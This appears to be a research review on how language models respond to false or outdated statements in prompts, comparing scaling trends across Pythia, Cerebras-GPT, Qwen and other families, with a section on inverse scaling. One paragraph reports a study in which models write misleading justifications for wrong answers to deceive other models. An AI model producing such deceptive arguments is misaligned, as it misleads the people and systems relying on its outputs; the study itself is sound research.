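Fouilhé and colleagues examined which answer language models give when the prompt contradicts their stored knowledge. They tested 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families on 47,299 prompts about capitals, in which a statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" comes before a question about Poland's capital.

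Larger models gave the stored answer more often. The rank correlation between model size and the rate of stored answers was +0.48 for capitals, where +1 would mean that every larger model had a higher rate. For five other kinds of fact, it ranged from +0.43 to +0.81. Some of this trend arises simply because larger models know more facts. The GPT-2 models and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name who wrote a book even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no stored answer to give.

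The trend also differs between model families and kinds of fact. For capitals, the correlation was +0.90 in the base Qwen3 models but only +0.14 in the versions with further training. For company headquarters in Pythia, the correlation was −0.56.

To help separate copying from following a claim, Fouilhé and colleagues changed the sentence to "The capital of Poland is not London". Neither the sentence nor the model's stored knowledge supports "London", so a model that still ranks it above "Warsaw" is probably copying. The table shows how often models ranked the named city above the real capital.

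| Pythia model | Sentence asserts the false capital | Sentence denies it |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96% | 97% |
| 410M | 89% | 81% |
| 1B | 84% | 68% |
| 1.4B | 47% | 27% |
| 2.8B | 29% | 9% |
| 6.9B | 54% | 23% |
| 12B | 51% | 9% |

The word "not" makes almost no difference in the smallest model but cuts the named city's share from 51% to 9% in the largest. Larger Pythia models are evidently more sensitive to what the sentence claims. But their answers often follow the claim even when it is false, which is unexpected if a filter against falsehoods improves steadily with scale.

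The asserted false capital also wins more often at 12 billion parameters than at 2.8 billion, even though Kukreja and colleagues found that its logit shift decreases from the smaller model to the larger. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain this, because all Pythia models from 1.4 billion parameters up recall at least 85% of capitals when the prompt contains no false statement. The two studies phrase the query differently, which may matter more.

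Phrasing has large effects. Qwen3-14B never preferred the stored capital when the prompt ended with a standard question, but did so 95% of the time when it ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. When the false sentence was repeated once, Pythia models of every size preferred the false capital 85% to 97% of the time. In Pythia-2.8B, a passage about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the false capital's share from 29% to 93%, but the same passage lowered it in many Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. A filter that checked each statement against a stored fact shouldn't depend so heavily on the surrounding text.

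### False hints in multiple-choice questions

*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) provides earlier evidence that larger models are better at resisting false statements. The study added hints such as "(hint: the correct answer is A)" to multiple-choice questions where A was wrong, and compared a smaller and a larger instruction-tuned model from each of four families, Llama, Gemma, Phi and Mistral. On average across the benchmarks, the larger model in each family lost a smaller share of its accuracy when given these hints.

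The table gives the accuracy of the two Llama-3.1 models on three benchmarks. MMLU covers general knowledge, GPQA graduate-level science and LogiQA2 logical reasoning.

| Benchmark and model | No hint | False hint | True hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 8B | 68% | 14% | 100% |
| MMLU, 70B | 82% | 58% | 99% |
| GPQA, 8B | 36% | 0% | 100% |
| GPQA, 70B | 42% | 3% | 100% |
| LogiQA2, 8B | 55% | 29% | 87% |
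| LogiQA2, 70B | 71% | 32% | 98% |

The true hints, included as a control, show that the larger models do use hints. On MMLU, the 70B model behaved as a useful filter should, keeping most of its accuracy after false hints and correcting nearly all of its mistakes after true ones.

On GPQA, however, the same model followed almost every hint, true or false. Its accuracy without a hint was much lower than on MMLU, at 42%, where guessing would give 25%. Its resistance on MMLU therefore seems to depend on being able to answer the particular question rather than on a general ability to recognise bad hints.

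The LogiQA2 results, which appear only in the appendix, go against the main finding. In all four families, the larger model lost a greater share of its accuracy when given false hints. For Llama, the smaller model lost 47% of its accuracy and the larger one lost 55%.

In a second control, Samsami and colleagues told the models to choose a wrong answer on purpose, so low accuracy meant that a model had followed the instruction. On MMLU, Llama's accuracy fell to 43% in the 8B model and 18% in the 70B model, so the larger model followed the instruction better. The larger Gemma model followed it less well than the smaller one, with an accuracy of 40% compared with 32%.

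Samsami and colleagues also considered whether the larger models had memorised the benchmark. Most models scored above chance on MMLU when shown only the answer options. But so did DCLM-7B, whose training data contained no MMLU questions, which suggests that some answers can be guessed from the options alone. The researchers conclude that memorisation is unlikely to explain the resistance, though they can't rule it out.

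The advantage of larger models also shrinks when a false claim comes with an argument. In *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*, Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) had Llama-2 models and GPT-3.5 write justifications for wrong verdicts on MMLU answers, then had the same models judge those answers after reading the justifications. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70% to about 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. More capable models resisted only slightly better. When the models saw only an assertion that an answer was correct or incorrect, without an argument, GPT-3.5 was much harder to mislead than Llama-2-7B.

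### When the text should win

Some tasks require a model to preserve a statement even if it contradicts the model's stored knowledge. *When Less is More* (Guo, Liu et al., 2026) studied one such task, context compression. A compressor model turns a passage into a much smaller set of vectors, and a decoder model reconstructs the passage from them.

Larger compressors often reconstructed the text less faithfully. A white strawberry in the original could become red in the reconstruction, an error that Guo and colleagues call knowledge overwriting. They measured it with questions about deliberately false details in the passages. On FaithEval, one of their two datasets for this test, with each vector representing 16 tokens, accuracy was 0.71 for a 4-billion-parameter compressor and 0.55 for a 90-billion-parameter one.

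Those two compressors come from different families, Qwen and Llama. Within Llama 3.2, accuracy fell from 0.73 at 3 billion parameters to 0.63 at 11 billion and 0.55 at 90 billion. Within Qwen3, it was 0.71 at 4 billion, 0.72 at 8 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion. The Llama comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either, because the two larger models can also process images and the smaller ones can't.

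Larger compressors also led to more paraphrasing where the task called for exact reproduction, sometimes with a change of meaning, as when "Alice hit Bob" becomes "Bob hit Alice". From the 3B to the 90B Llama compressor, accuracy on detailed questions about ordinary web text fell from 0.75 to 0.56. Over the same range, a standard measure of word overlap with the original rose from 0.81 to 0.86, so the usual score concealed the problem. (The concept heads that Feucht and colleagues identified can also produce paraphrases, but Guo and colleagues didn't examine attention heads.)

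In both this study and that of Kukreja and colleagues, text that contradicts stored knowledge has less effect on the output when the model is larger. Here that trend appears harmful, but much of the decline in accuracy may be a general loss of detail rather than a special tendency to replace false statements, because accuracy fell about as much on ordinary web text as on false details.

Differences in set-up also limit the comparison. Guo and colleagues trained their compressors to reconstruct text, whereas Kukreja and colleagues used models without this training. Compression also discards information, so the decoder has to fill gaps with likely guesses. Guo and colleagues' main experiments used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama decoder throughout, which never saw the original passage and may have had more trouble with larger compressors' vectors. When they switched to Qwen decoders, the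 8B compressor still did worst on false details, but usually by only a few percentage points, and they tested no larger compressors.

### Accepting corrections

A test of useful filtering needs both errors the model should reject and corrections it should accept. Wu and colleagues measured both with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news. They gave each model a document containing either the right answer or an altered one. They looked separately at cases where only the model's own answer was right and cases where only the document was right.

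Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, in about 90% of cases. But when the document gave a wrong answer, GPT-4o adopted it in 61% of cases and Claude Opus in only 31%. A model can therefore be better at rejecting errors without being worse at accepting corrections.

These corrections were probably easier than the one about Burundi's capital. Wu and colleagues found that models were more likely to adopt a document's answer when they assigned a lower probability to their own, and many of the wrong answers in the test were presumably guesses. An outdated fact is harder to correct because it may have appeared thousands of times in the training data, leading the model to assign it a high probability.

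A model may also be able to resist an error that it follows by default. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a single false sentence before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false sentence 98% to 99% of the time. On a sample of 100 questions, telling the models to use their own knowledge and warning them that the document might contain errors cut this to between 6% and 12%.

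These models are far more capable than any in the Cerebras-GPT family, yet by default they accepted nearly every false statement. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, since Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence about 99% of the time for the best-known third of subjects. Training to follow instructions may have taught them to rely on text from the user. So although false statements influence larger base models less, we can infer little from this about how a deployed assistant will respond to them.

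Confidence mattered more when a model had given its own answer earlier in the conversation. Jeripity Venkata found that Claude then switched to the false answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects and 72% of the best known. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that conflicting passages reduced accuracy even when models were told to rely only on stored knowledge, though less plausible passages reduced it less.

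### Telling outdated evidence from current evidence

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) provides the closest real equivalent of the two capital-city cases. It collects 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, where official sources once supported one answer and now support another. For example, the US Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine in 2024, four decades after establishing that courts should often defer to government agencies. An older document about the doctrine was accurate when it was written but gives the wrong answer today.

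Four open models, small and large versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, followed current documents in 97% to 100% of trials. When they were instructed to follow the document and it was outdated, they abandoned 17% to 91% of the answers they had previously got right, depending on the model and field. Ahmed and colleagues found no systematic difference between small and large models. Even GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing a single outdated document.

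In another test, each model answered twice about 50 of the reversals with the same document, once for a date when the document still applied and once for a later date when it didn't. Changing the date alone changed the answers only modestly. When the prompt also stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B switched in 47 cases when a sentence gave this end date and in all 50 when a table did. The smaller models improved less.

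Size does seem to help here, but the prompt supplied the hardest part, the expiry date. The model only needed to compare two dates and choose the matching answer. A sentence such as "The capital of Burundi is Gitega" normally comes without an expiry date, and the larger models were much less reliable when they had to work out for themselves whether a document still applied.

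## Testing the divergence across model families

Kukreja and colleagues found the same opposite trends in Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. They take this as strong evidence that the trends come from the transformer, the attention-based design behind most language models, rather than from how these particular models learned. But the two families are too alike to support that conclusion. When Liu and Chu measured entrainment in four newer families, the trend for false statements ran in the opposite direction.

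### What Cerebras-GPT and Pythia have in common

A trend that appears in two model families can still come from something they share. Kukreja and colleagues count training data among the differences between Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, but Dey and colleagues trained Cerebras-GPT on the Pile, and Biderman and colleagues trained Pythia on it too.

The shared training text matters because models learn from it how often earlier words recur. The Pile combines 22 sources, including program code and scientific papers, in which names and technical terms recur often. Larger models may simply learn this repetition better, in which case models trained on other text could show a weaker trend or none.

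| | Cerebras-GPT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | The Pile | The Pile |
| Training tokens | 2.2 billion to 257 billion | 300 billion at every size |
| Tokens per parameter | About 20 | About 730 at 410M, 25 at 12B |
| Tokens per training step | 0.25 to 2.2 million | 2.1 million |
| Vocabulary | GPT-2's | Built from the Pile |
| Layer design | Close to GPT-3's | Attention and feed-forward parts run side by side, with a newer way of encoding word positions |
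| Instruction tuning | None | None |

The agreement between the families still makes it unlikely that one vocabulary, layer design or training schedule produces the trends on its own.

The vocabulary could still affect the size of the random-word shift. GPT-2's vocabulary has different tokens for the same word with and without a space in front. "Calculator" at the start of a prompt is therefore not the token that would follow "The capital of Germany is". The other distractors come at the end of a sentence, after a space, so they don't have this problem. Researchers could avoid it by starting every prompt, with or without context, with the same neutral word.

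Dey and colleagues report that the 2.7B Cerebras-GPT model predicts text better than the family's trend implies, which they attribute to a lucky choice of training settings. The model also behaves like a larger one in the entrainment results. Its shift after a false statement (2.46) is smaller than the 6.7B model's (2.77), and its random-word shift is 1.76, where the fitted line gives about 1.5. So the bend in the Cerebras-GPT curves at 2.7 billion parameters may partly reflect one unusual model.

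Checking this would take fairly little compute. Dey and colleagues have already trained second versions of the five smallest models with a method that lets all sizes share the same learning rate. The new versions' losses deviate from the family's trend by 0.04%, compared with 0.66% for the originals. If the bend disappeared in the new versions, the original 2.7B model would be the likely cause.

The number of attention heads also changes unevenly with model size. In Cerebras-GPT, it rises from 384 in the 1.3B model to 1,024 in the 2.7B model and stays there in the 6.7B model. The random-word shift changes similarly, rising from 1.28 to 1.76 and then only to 1.93. In Pythia, the 1B model has more than twice the parameters of the 410M model but a third of the heads, and their random-word shifts are almost the same (1.66 and 1.68).

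This means a curve plotted against parameters may partly reflect the number of heads, but it doesn't establish that heads matter more than size. When I fit a power law to the number of heads instead of parameters, R² for the random-word shift rises from 0.91 to 0.95 in Cerebras-GPT but falls from 0.92 to 0.83 in Pythia.

### Two kinds of scaling

Since training text grows with model size only in Cerebras-GPT, comparing the two families' exponents gives a rough estimate of its effect. Suppose that the distractor's shift depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$ like this:

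$$E(N, D) = a \cdot N^{b} \cdot D^{c}$$

In Pythia, $D$ is constant, so the fitted exponent is $b$. In Cerebras-GPT, $D = 20N$, so the fitted exponent is $b + c$. Subtracting the first exponent from the second gives $c$, the effect of training text, which is about +0.06 for random words and −0.07 for false statements. Ten times as much text would raise the random-word shift and lower the false-statement shift by about 15% each, so parameters would account for most of both trends.

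This estimate assumes that the families are otherwise identical. Pairs of models of similar size suggest that they aren't. The table shows how many logits each context takes off the right answer's margin. A negative number means the margin grew. (The Pythia figures again come from subtracting the two listed shifts.)

| Context | Cerebras-GPT 1.3B | Pythia 1.4B | Cerebras-GPT 13B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
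| Related | 1.99 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| Irrelevant | 3.75 | 2.01 | 4.44 | 2.37 |
| Random | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.18 | 2.42 |
| Counterfactual | 1.11 | 0.24 | 1.07 | −1.28 |

Pythia 1.4B was trained on 11 times as much text as Cerebras-GPT 1.3B, but Pythia 12B was trained on only 1.2 times as much as Cerebras-GPT 13B. The two largest models also predict unseen text from the Pile about equally well. If the amount of training text caused the differences between the families, those differences should nearly disappear in the larger pair.

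The models in each pair differ. In both pairs, an irrelevant statement hurts the Cerebras-GPT model's performance almost twice as much as the other model's, and the difference after a false statement is bigger in the pair of larger models. Something else must have a large effect, such as the vocabulary, the layer design or chance variation between training runs.

The damage from a random word is more consistent, differing by 0.36 logits within the smaller pair of models and 0.24 within the larger pair. The evidence that copying after random words grows with scale is therefore stronger than the evidence for the opposing trend, at least for models trained on the Pile.

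Kukreja and colleagues suggest that training details set the constant $a$, while the exponent reflects the architecture. Results from two model families aren't enough to establish this, especially when the families have the same training text and different layer designs.

### Entrainment in twenty newer models

Liu and Chu studied the effect of size in 20 models: three from Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), seven from Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), six from Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion) and four from Gemma-3 (1 to 27 billion). As in their search for shared attention heads, they measured the average rise in log-probability per token when a model repeats the context sentence. For a sentence $c$ with $n$ tokens and a query $q$, this is

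$$\mathcal{E} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log P(c_i \mid c, q, c_{<i}) - \log P(c_i \mid q, c_{<i})\right]$$

Here $c_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $i$.

The two sets of questions come from LRE and the World Values Survey, an international survey of opinions. The LRE set has 297 facts for contexts and another 297 for queries. A typical survey prompt puts a statement about wanting neighbours who share one's language before the question "How important is family in your life?" GPT-5.4 wrote a supporting and an opposing statement for each survey item. The test covers 130 items, but the contexts come from only five others, so the trend for opinions could depend heavily on those five.

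Entrainment on opinion statements falls as models grow. In Qwen3, it drops from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. This means that seeing the statement first makes its tokens, by geometric mean, about 50 times as probable in the smallest model and 28 times as probable in the largest. Entrainment on true factual statements also falls with size, which agrees with Kukreja and colleagues' result for a related condition.

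After false statements, however, entrainment rises slightly with model size. Liu and Chu conclude that smaller models are less prone than larger ones to repeating a false statement, the reverse of what Kukreja and colleagues found.

The opinion result also fits poorly with the idea that off-topic sentences have a growing effect. A view about neighbours doesn't answer a question about family, so it resembles an irrelevant statement, but its entrainment falls. The comparison is only approximate, because both opinions come from the same survey and have a similar style.

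Liu and Chu found a different trend for sentences that were not in the prompt. They scored opinion statements that neither appeared in the context nor answered the query. The context raised the statements' average log-probability by roughly 0.4 to 0.6 in the smallest model of each family and 0.8 to 1.0 in the largest. For statements that did answer the query, the increase in Qwen3 grew from 0.06 to 0.27.

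They suggest that larger models pick up the topic or style of the context and favour similar sentences, while smaller models rely more on repeating its words. That is plausible, but the statements probably also share many common words, such as "I" and "because". Some of the increase could therefore be ordinary entrainment on those words. Removing the shared words from the average would help separate the two effects.

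Liu and Chu tested neither random words nor unrelated facts. Their results therefore say little about whether mechanical copying grows with size.

The best evidence from outside the Pile still comes from the Llama-2 pair that Niu and colleagues tested. A random word becomes 13 times as probable on average in the 7B model and 27 times in the 13B model. From the 7B to the 13B model, the loss of margin grows after random words and irrelevant statements and shrinks slightly after related ones (2.91 to 2.79). These changes match the directions in Cerebras-GPT, but they come from just two models.

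### Why the results for false statements might disagree

| | Kukreja and colleagues | Liu and Chu |
|---|---|---|
| Unit scored | One token, the distractor | Every token of the context sentence |
| Measure | Change in logit | Average change in log-probability |
| Form of the query | Mostly a sentence to complete | A question |
| "Counterfactual" | A wrong answer to the query, usually in the query's own words | A wrong answer to the query, as a statement |
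| Models | Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, up to 13B | Llama-2, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, up to 72B |
| Trend after related true statements | Falls | Falls |
| Trend after false statements | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Trend after irrelevant statements | Rises | Not tested |
| Trend after random words | Rises | Not tested |

Averaging over a sentence could alone reverse the trend. In "Tokyo is part of France.", only "France" is false. If the gain on "France" fell by 3 as models grew and the gain on each of the other five tokens rose by 0.7, the average would still rise by about 0.1. Both studies could then be right, since larger models would be better at repeating the sentence overall but less prone to repeat its false answer.

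Another possible cause is that a log-probability can't rise above zero. Suppose a small model gives the tokens of "Paris is part of France" an average log-probability of −4.2 without the context and −0.3 with it. A larger model predicts the fact better without the context, so it might go from −3.7 to −0.3. Both models are then equally likely to repeat the sentence when given the context, but measured entrainment is 3.9 for the small model and 3.4 for the larger one.

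The opposite can happen with a false sentence. A larger model is more certain that Tokyo isn't in France, so a sentence saying it is has a lower log-probability without context and more room to rise when context is added. Greater knowledge could therefore produce both of Liu and Chu's factual trends without any change in copying. Plotting the scores with and without context separately would show whether this happened.

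A difference in how the two studies use "counterfactual" is a less likely cause, because the false statements directly contradict the query in both, at least in the examples that Kukreja and colleagues print.

Some of their results are surprising because prompts like these invite copying by repeating the query's wording. In Pythia-12B, the right answer is 5.47 logits ahead on average, yet that model preferred the false capital about half the time in the test by Fouilhé and colleagues. That test covers only capitals and phrases the query differently, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But such a weak effect might be easier to explain if the false statement were about another subject, as in the design of Niu and colleagues.

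The full set of prompts would show which design the averages reflect. Niu et al. and Liu and Chu both link to their code. The ACL Anthology entry for *Better and Worse with Scale* has the paper and a checklist but no code or data.

### The effect of instruction tuning

Neither Cerebras-GPT nor Pythia includes instruction-tuned models, so the original trends may not apply to the assistants people use. Liu and Chu's free-answer test covers base and instruction-tuned versions of three models. The table shows accuracy in percent.

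| Model | No context | True statement, another subject | False statement, same subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 |

Context harms the tuned versions much less, although false statements still lower their scores by 12 to 24 percentage points. But tuning barely changes entrainment. With true statements as context, the average rise in log-probability goes from 2.42 to 2.32 in Gemma, from 2.11 to 2.14 in Llama and from 1.67 to 1.48 in Mistral.

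Some of the errors probably have little to do with copying. Base Gemma does worse after a true statement than after a false one, which copying alone wouldn't predict. In another condition, the context was the model's own earlier answer to the question. Copying that answer would have preserved every correct response, but tuned Gemma's accuracy fell from 80.8% to 53.2%. Perhaps the models didn't treat some of these prompts as questions to answer.

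In the averages from Niu and colleagues, tuning improved how Llama-3.1-8B uses sentences in its context but did not reduce the effect of a random word. The loss of margin fell from 3.33 to 1.55 logits after a related statement and from 6.15 to 4.47 after an irrelevant one. After a random word, the loss was nearly the same in the base and tuned versions (5.18 and 5.28).

Tuning could also change how entrainment varies with size. Fouilhé and colleagues found a strong link between size and stored answers in base Qwen3 models, but only a weak one after tuning. Liu and Chu turned off Qwen3's "thinking mode", which suggests they used the tuned versions. If so, their Qwen3 trend isn't directly comparable with results from base models such as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia.

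### A test that would separate the explanations

A useful replication would use the same distractor in every context. The following four sentences all introduce "Munich" before "The capital of Germany is".

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| About Germany | The third-largest city in Germany is Munich. | The capital of Germany is Munich. |
| About another place | The capital of Bavaria is Munich. | The capital of France is Munich. |

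A fifth context, the bare word "Munich.", would measure copying without a surrounding sentence. The score of "Munich" without context is the same in all five cases, so it can't cause differences between their trends. Random words and irrelevant statements should stay in the experiment to allow comparison with the earlier results.

The explanations predict different patterns as models grow, relative to the bare word:

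- If larger models check statements against stored facts, "Munich" should lose influence after both false sentences but not after the true ones.
- If they discount sentences about the wrong subject, it should lose influence after the sentences about Bavaria and France.
- If small models mainly repeat familiar wording, the fall should be steepest after "The capital of Germany is Munich" and much weaker after a paraphrase of it.

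*ENTRAP-VL* (2026) takes a similar approach for models that process images as well as text. Its 1,500 hand-picked items vary association and truth separately. It was released without any measurements, so it offers a design to borrow but no evidence about the effect of model size.

For each prompt, researchers should record the logits and log-probabilities of both answers, the score of the whole sentence and the model's free response, all with and without context. If the logit shift of "Munich" fell while the sentence score rose on the same prompts, the disagreement between Kukreja et al. and Liu and Chu would come from their different measures. If both scores moved in the same direction, differences in the models or prompts would more likely explain it.

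Pythia's training checkpoints can separate the effect of model size from the effect of the amount of training text. Biderman and colleagues saved 154 checkpoints of each model, including one roughly every 2.1 billion tokens. After 13,000 steps, Pythia 1.4B had seen about 27 billion tokens, close to the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Cerebras-GPT. Pythia 6.9B reached that ratio after about 66,000 steps.

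Researchers could use such checkpoints to fit one curve at a fixed ratio and another at a fixed 300 billion tokens, both within one family. The comparison would be imperfect, because an unfinished model differs from one whose training was planned to stop at that point, but it would estimate $c$ much better than comparing two different families.

Pythia also makes it possible to measure chance variation. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) used ten training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Measuring entrainment in all of these runs would show how much a shift varies between runs of the same size. The paper used only one run per size above 410 million parameters, so the variation in larger models would remain unknown.

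Their study is also a good example of how to test whether a pattern depends on architecture. They asked how well simple statistics, such as a word's frequency and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words, predict the probabilities that models assign. Besides Pythia, they tested models trained on another corpus, OpenWebText, including small Mamba and RWKV models, which aren't transformers. In every case, predictions first followed the frequency of single words and then the frequency of increasingly long sequences. Similarity to the context always had some influence, though its strength varied.

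That study didn't measure the copying of repeated words, but its models could help test the claim about transformers. If random words also became more likely in Mamba and RWKV models, entrainment itself wouldn't depend on the transformer architecture. Testing the size trend would require several sizes of each design, but the study's Mamba and RWKV models all have between 130 and 169 million parameters.

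Experiments on newer families such as Qwen3 and Gemma-3 would test whether the trends extend beyond models trained on the Pile. These families differ from Pythia in many ways, so if the trends didn't replicate, the cause would be unclear. Including base and tuned versions at each size would at least isolate the effect of tuning. If the Llama-3.1-8B result holds for other models, tuning should reduce the damage from related statements at every size and leave the random-word trend largely unchanged.

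## When failures that grow with size persist and when they reverse

An ability and a failure can both grow as language models get larger. Whether a larger model does better or worse on a task then depends on which of the two grows faster and how strong each was initially. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance on a task gets worse with size, and several such trends have reversed in even larger models.

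### A score made of two growing parts

Suppose an ability adds to a model's score on some task, a failure subtracts from it, and both grow as power laws:

$$S(n) = A\,n^{\alpha} - F\,n^{\beta}$$

Here $n$ is the model's size relative to the smallest model, $A$ and $F$ are the strengths of the ability and the failure in the smallest model, and both exponents are positive. The table varies only $A$, with $\alpha = 0.2$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $F = 1$.

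| Relative size | A = 3 | A = 2 | A = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.76 | 1.17 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.04 | −0.21 |
| 1,000 | 4.00 | 0.02 | −1.97 |

Both parts grow in every column, yet the score rises in the first, turns in the second and falls in the third. The turning point is

$$n^{*} = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta F}\right)^{1/(\beta - \alpha)}$$

which is about 1,024 for $A = 3$, 18 for $A = 2$ and 1 for $A = 1.5$. Halving the ability's starting strength therefore moves the turn from a thousandfold increase in size to the very beginning, so small errors in measuring small models can ruin a prediction about large ones.

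If the ability has the larger exponent, the score can fall and then recover. Swapping the exponents and starting strengths in the middle column gives −1.00, −1.17, −1.04 and −0.02, which is a shallow U.

A single power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, but a difference of two power laws curves, because its slope depends on the balance between the two parts, which shifts with size unless the exponents are equal. Over a limited range, the curve can be too slight to notice. A line fitted to the first three values for $A = 3$ has an R² of 0.995, but its slope of 0.12 matches neither exponent. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) points out that the simple forms can't change direction, so a single power law can't fit a reversal.

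### The shape of the entrainment curves

In the simplest version of Kukreja and colleagues' account of false statements, the distractor's logit shift is copying minus filtering, and both grow with model size. The formula above then applies, with copying as the first part and filtering as the second.

That version predicts that once a positive difference of this kind starts to fall, each further tenfold increase in size reduces it by more than the previous one did, as in the right-hand column of the table.

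The measured shifts mostly fall more slowly as models grow. In Cerebras-GPT, the shift after a false statement drops by 5.15 logits from 111 million to 1.3 billion parameters, but by only 2.24 over the next tenfold increase. The fall speeds up somewhat on the way to the 2.7B model, then nearly stops. In Pythia, the shift falls by 2.3 logits per tenfold increase up to 2.8 billion parameters and by 1.4 after that. So simply subtracting one growing power law from another gives the wrong shape in both families.

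Filtering could instead remove a growing proportion of the copying as models get larger. The shift would then be the product of two power laws, one for copying and one for the share of it that gets through the filter, and its exponent would be the sum of theirs. If copying in Pythia grows with the random-word exponent of +0.156, the share that gets through must have an exponent of −0.414 to give the total of −0.258. Each tenfold increase in model size would then reduce that share to 39% of its previous value.

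This version fits the straight lines, but so does a single effect that fades with an exponent of −0.258. The fit determines only the sum of the two exponents, and many pairs have the same sum, so a clean power law is weak evidence for two opposed processes.

Fitting a more flexible curve wouldn't help much with so few models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits training loss with a constant plus two power laws, which takes five adjustable numbers. The difference of two power laws takes four, and each entrainment curve has only six or seven points. Measuring copying and filtering separately would be more informative.

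### The Inverse Scaling Prize

*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. It drew 99 submissions, and 11 datasets won prizes. The organisers tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind whose training compute spanned more than five orders of magnitude. Some of the models were private, so contestants couldn't tailor their tasks to them.

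Human workers agreed with at least 98% of the labels in every winning dataset, so wrong answer keys don't explain the results. But contestants were looking for downward trends, so the number of winners is weak evidence of how common such trends are. All 11 prizes were in the lowest tier because no task convincingly demonstrated serious real-world consequences.

McKenzie and colleagues propose four causes:

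- Strong prior: the model prefers memorised text to what the prompt asks for.
- Unwanted imitation: the model reproduces human errors from its training text.
- Distractor task: the model does an easier task that resembles the real one.
- Spurious few-shot examples: the worked examples in the prompt are correct but share a misleading pattern.

To study copying, it is more useful to sort the tasks by whether the prompt influences the model too much or too little. In Hindsight Neglect, the prompt has too much influence. The model sees ten examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then judges whether another bet was a good decision. That bet had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and the player won. The correct answer is that the bet was a mistake, but many larger models follow the pattern in the examples and approve of it.

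The prompt has too little influence in Memo Trap, where the model has to end a famous quotation with a different word. For example, "Absence makes the heart grow" should end in "heavy", but larger models are increasingly likely to choose "fonder". Similarly, in Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence exactly, including a spelling mistake, but larger models often correct the mistake.

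Both kinds of failure can grow in the same models. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, ran the contest's multiple-choice tasks on eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training. Larger models and models trained on more text were less accurate on Memo Trap, in which the model has to depart from a memorised phrase, and on Pattern Match Suppression, in which it has to break off a repeating sequence such as "A, B, A, B".

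Performance on Resisting Correction instead improved with size in Pythia, although the 12B model got worse at it late in training. The improvement makes sense if copying gets stronger with size, since the task requires copying the mistake. "Strong prior" is therefore a poor guide to whether performance improves with size, because the contest attributes both Memo Trap and Resisting Correction to that cause. The p-values in this study are probably too small, since the 64 measurements per task come from only eight training runs.

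### What happened in a larger model

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) repeated the contest's tests on PaLM, a Google model family with up to 540 billion parameters. (Jerry Wei was first author of the separate study on flipped labels.) The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training compute as any model in the contest. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling. Six had become U-shaped, meaning that accuracy fell and then recovered, and one improved at every step.

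The table gives accuracy in percent for the ten tasks scored that way. The last column is the label that Wei and colleagues chose.

| Task | What a failing model follows | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Match Suppression | Repeating sequence in the prompt | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Into the Unknown | Information already in the prompt | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
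| Hindsight Neglect | Pattern in the examples | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | Most recent answer in the prompt | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |
| Memo Trap | Memorised quotation | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Resisting Correction | Corrected text | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | Usual meaning of a symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
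| NeQA | Question without its "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Sig Figs | Rounding to decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Modus Tollens | Common error in logic | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |

The reversal is strong for Hindsight Neglect, where the 540B model gets 88.3% right. It is weak for Memo Trap, where the same model does better than the 62B model but remains well below the 1B model and below the 50% expected from guessing.

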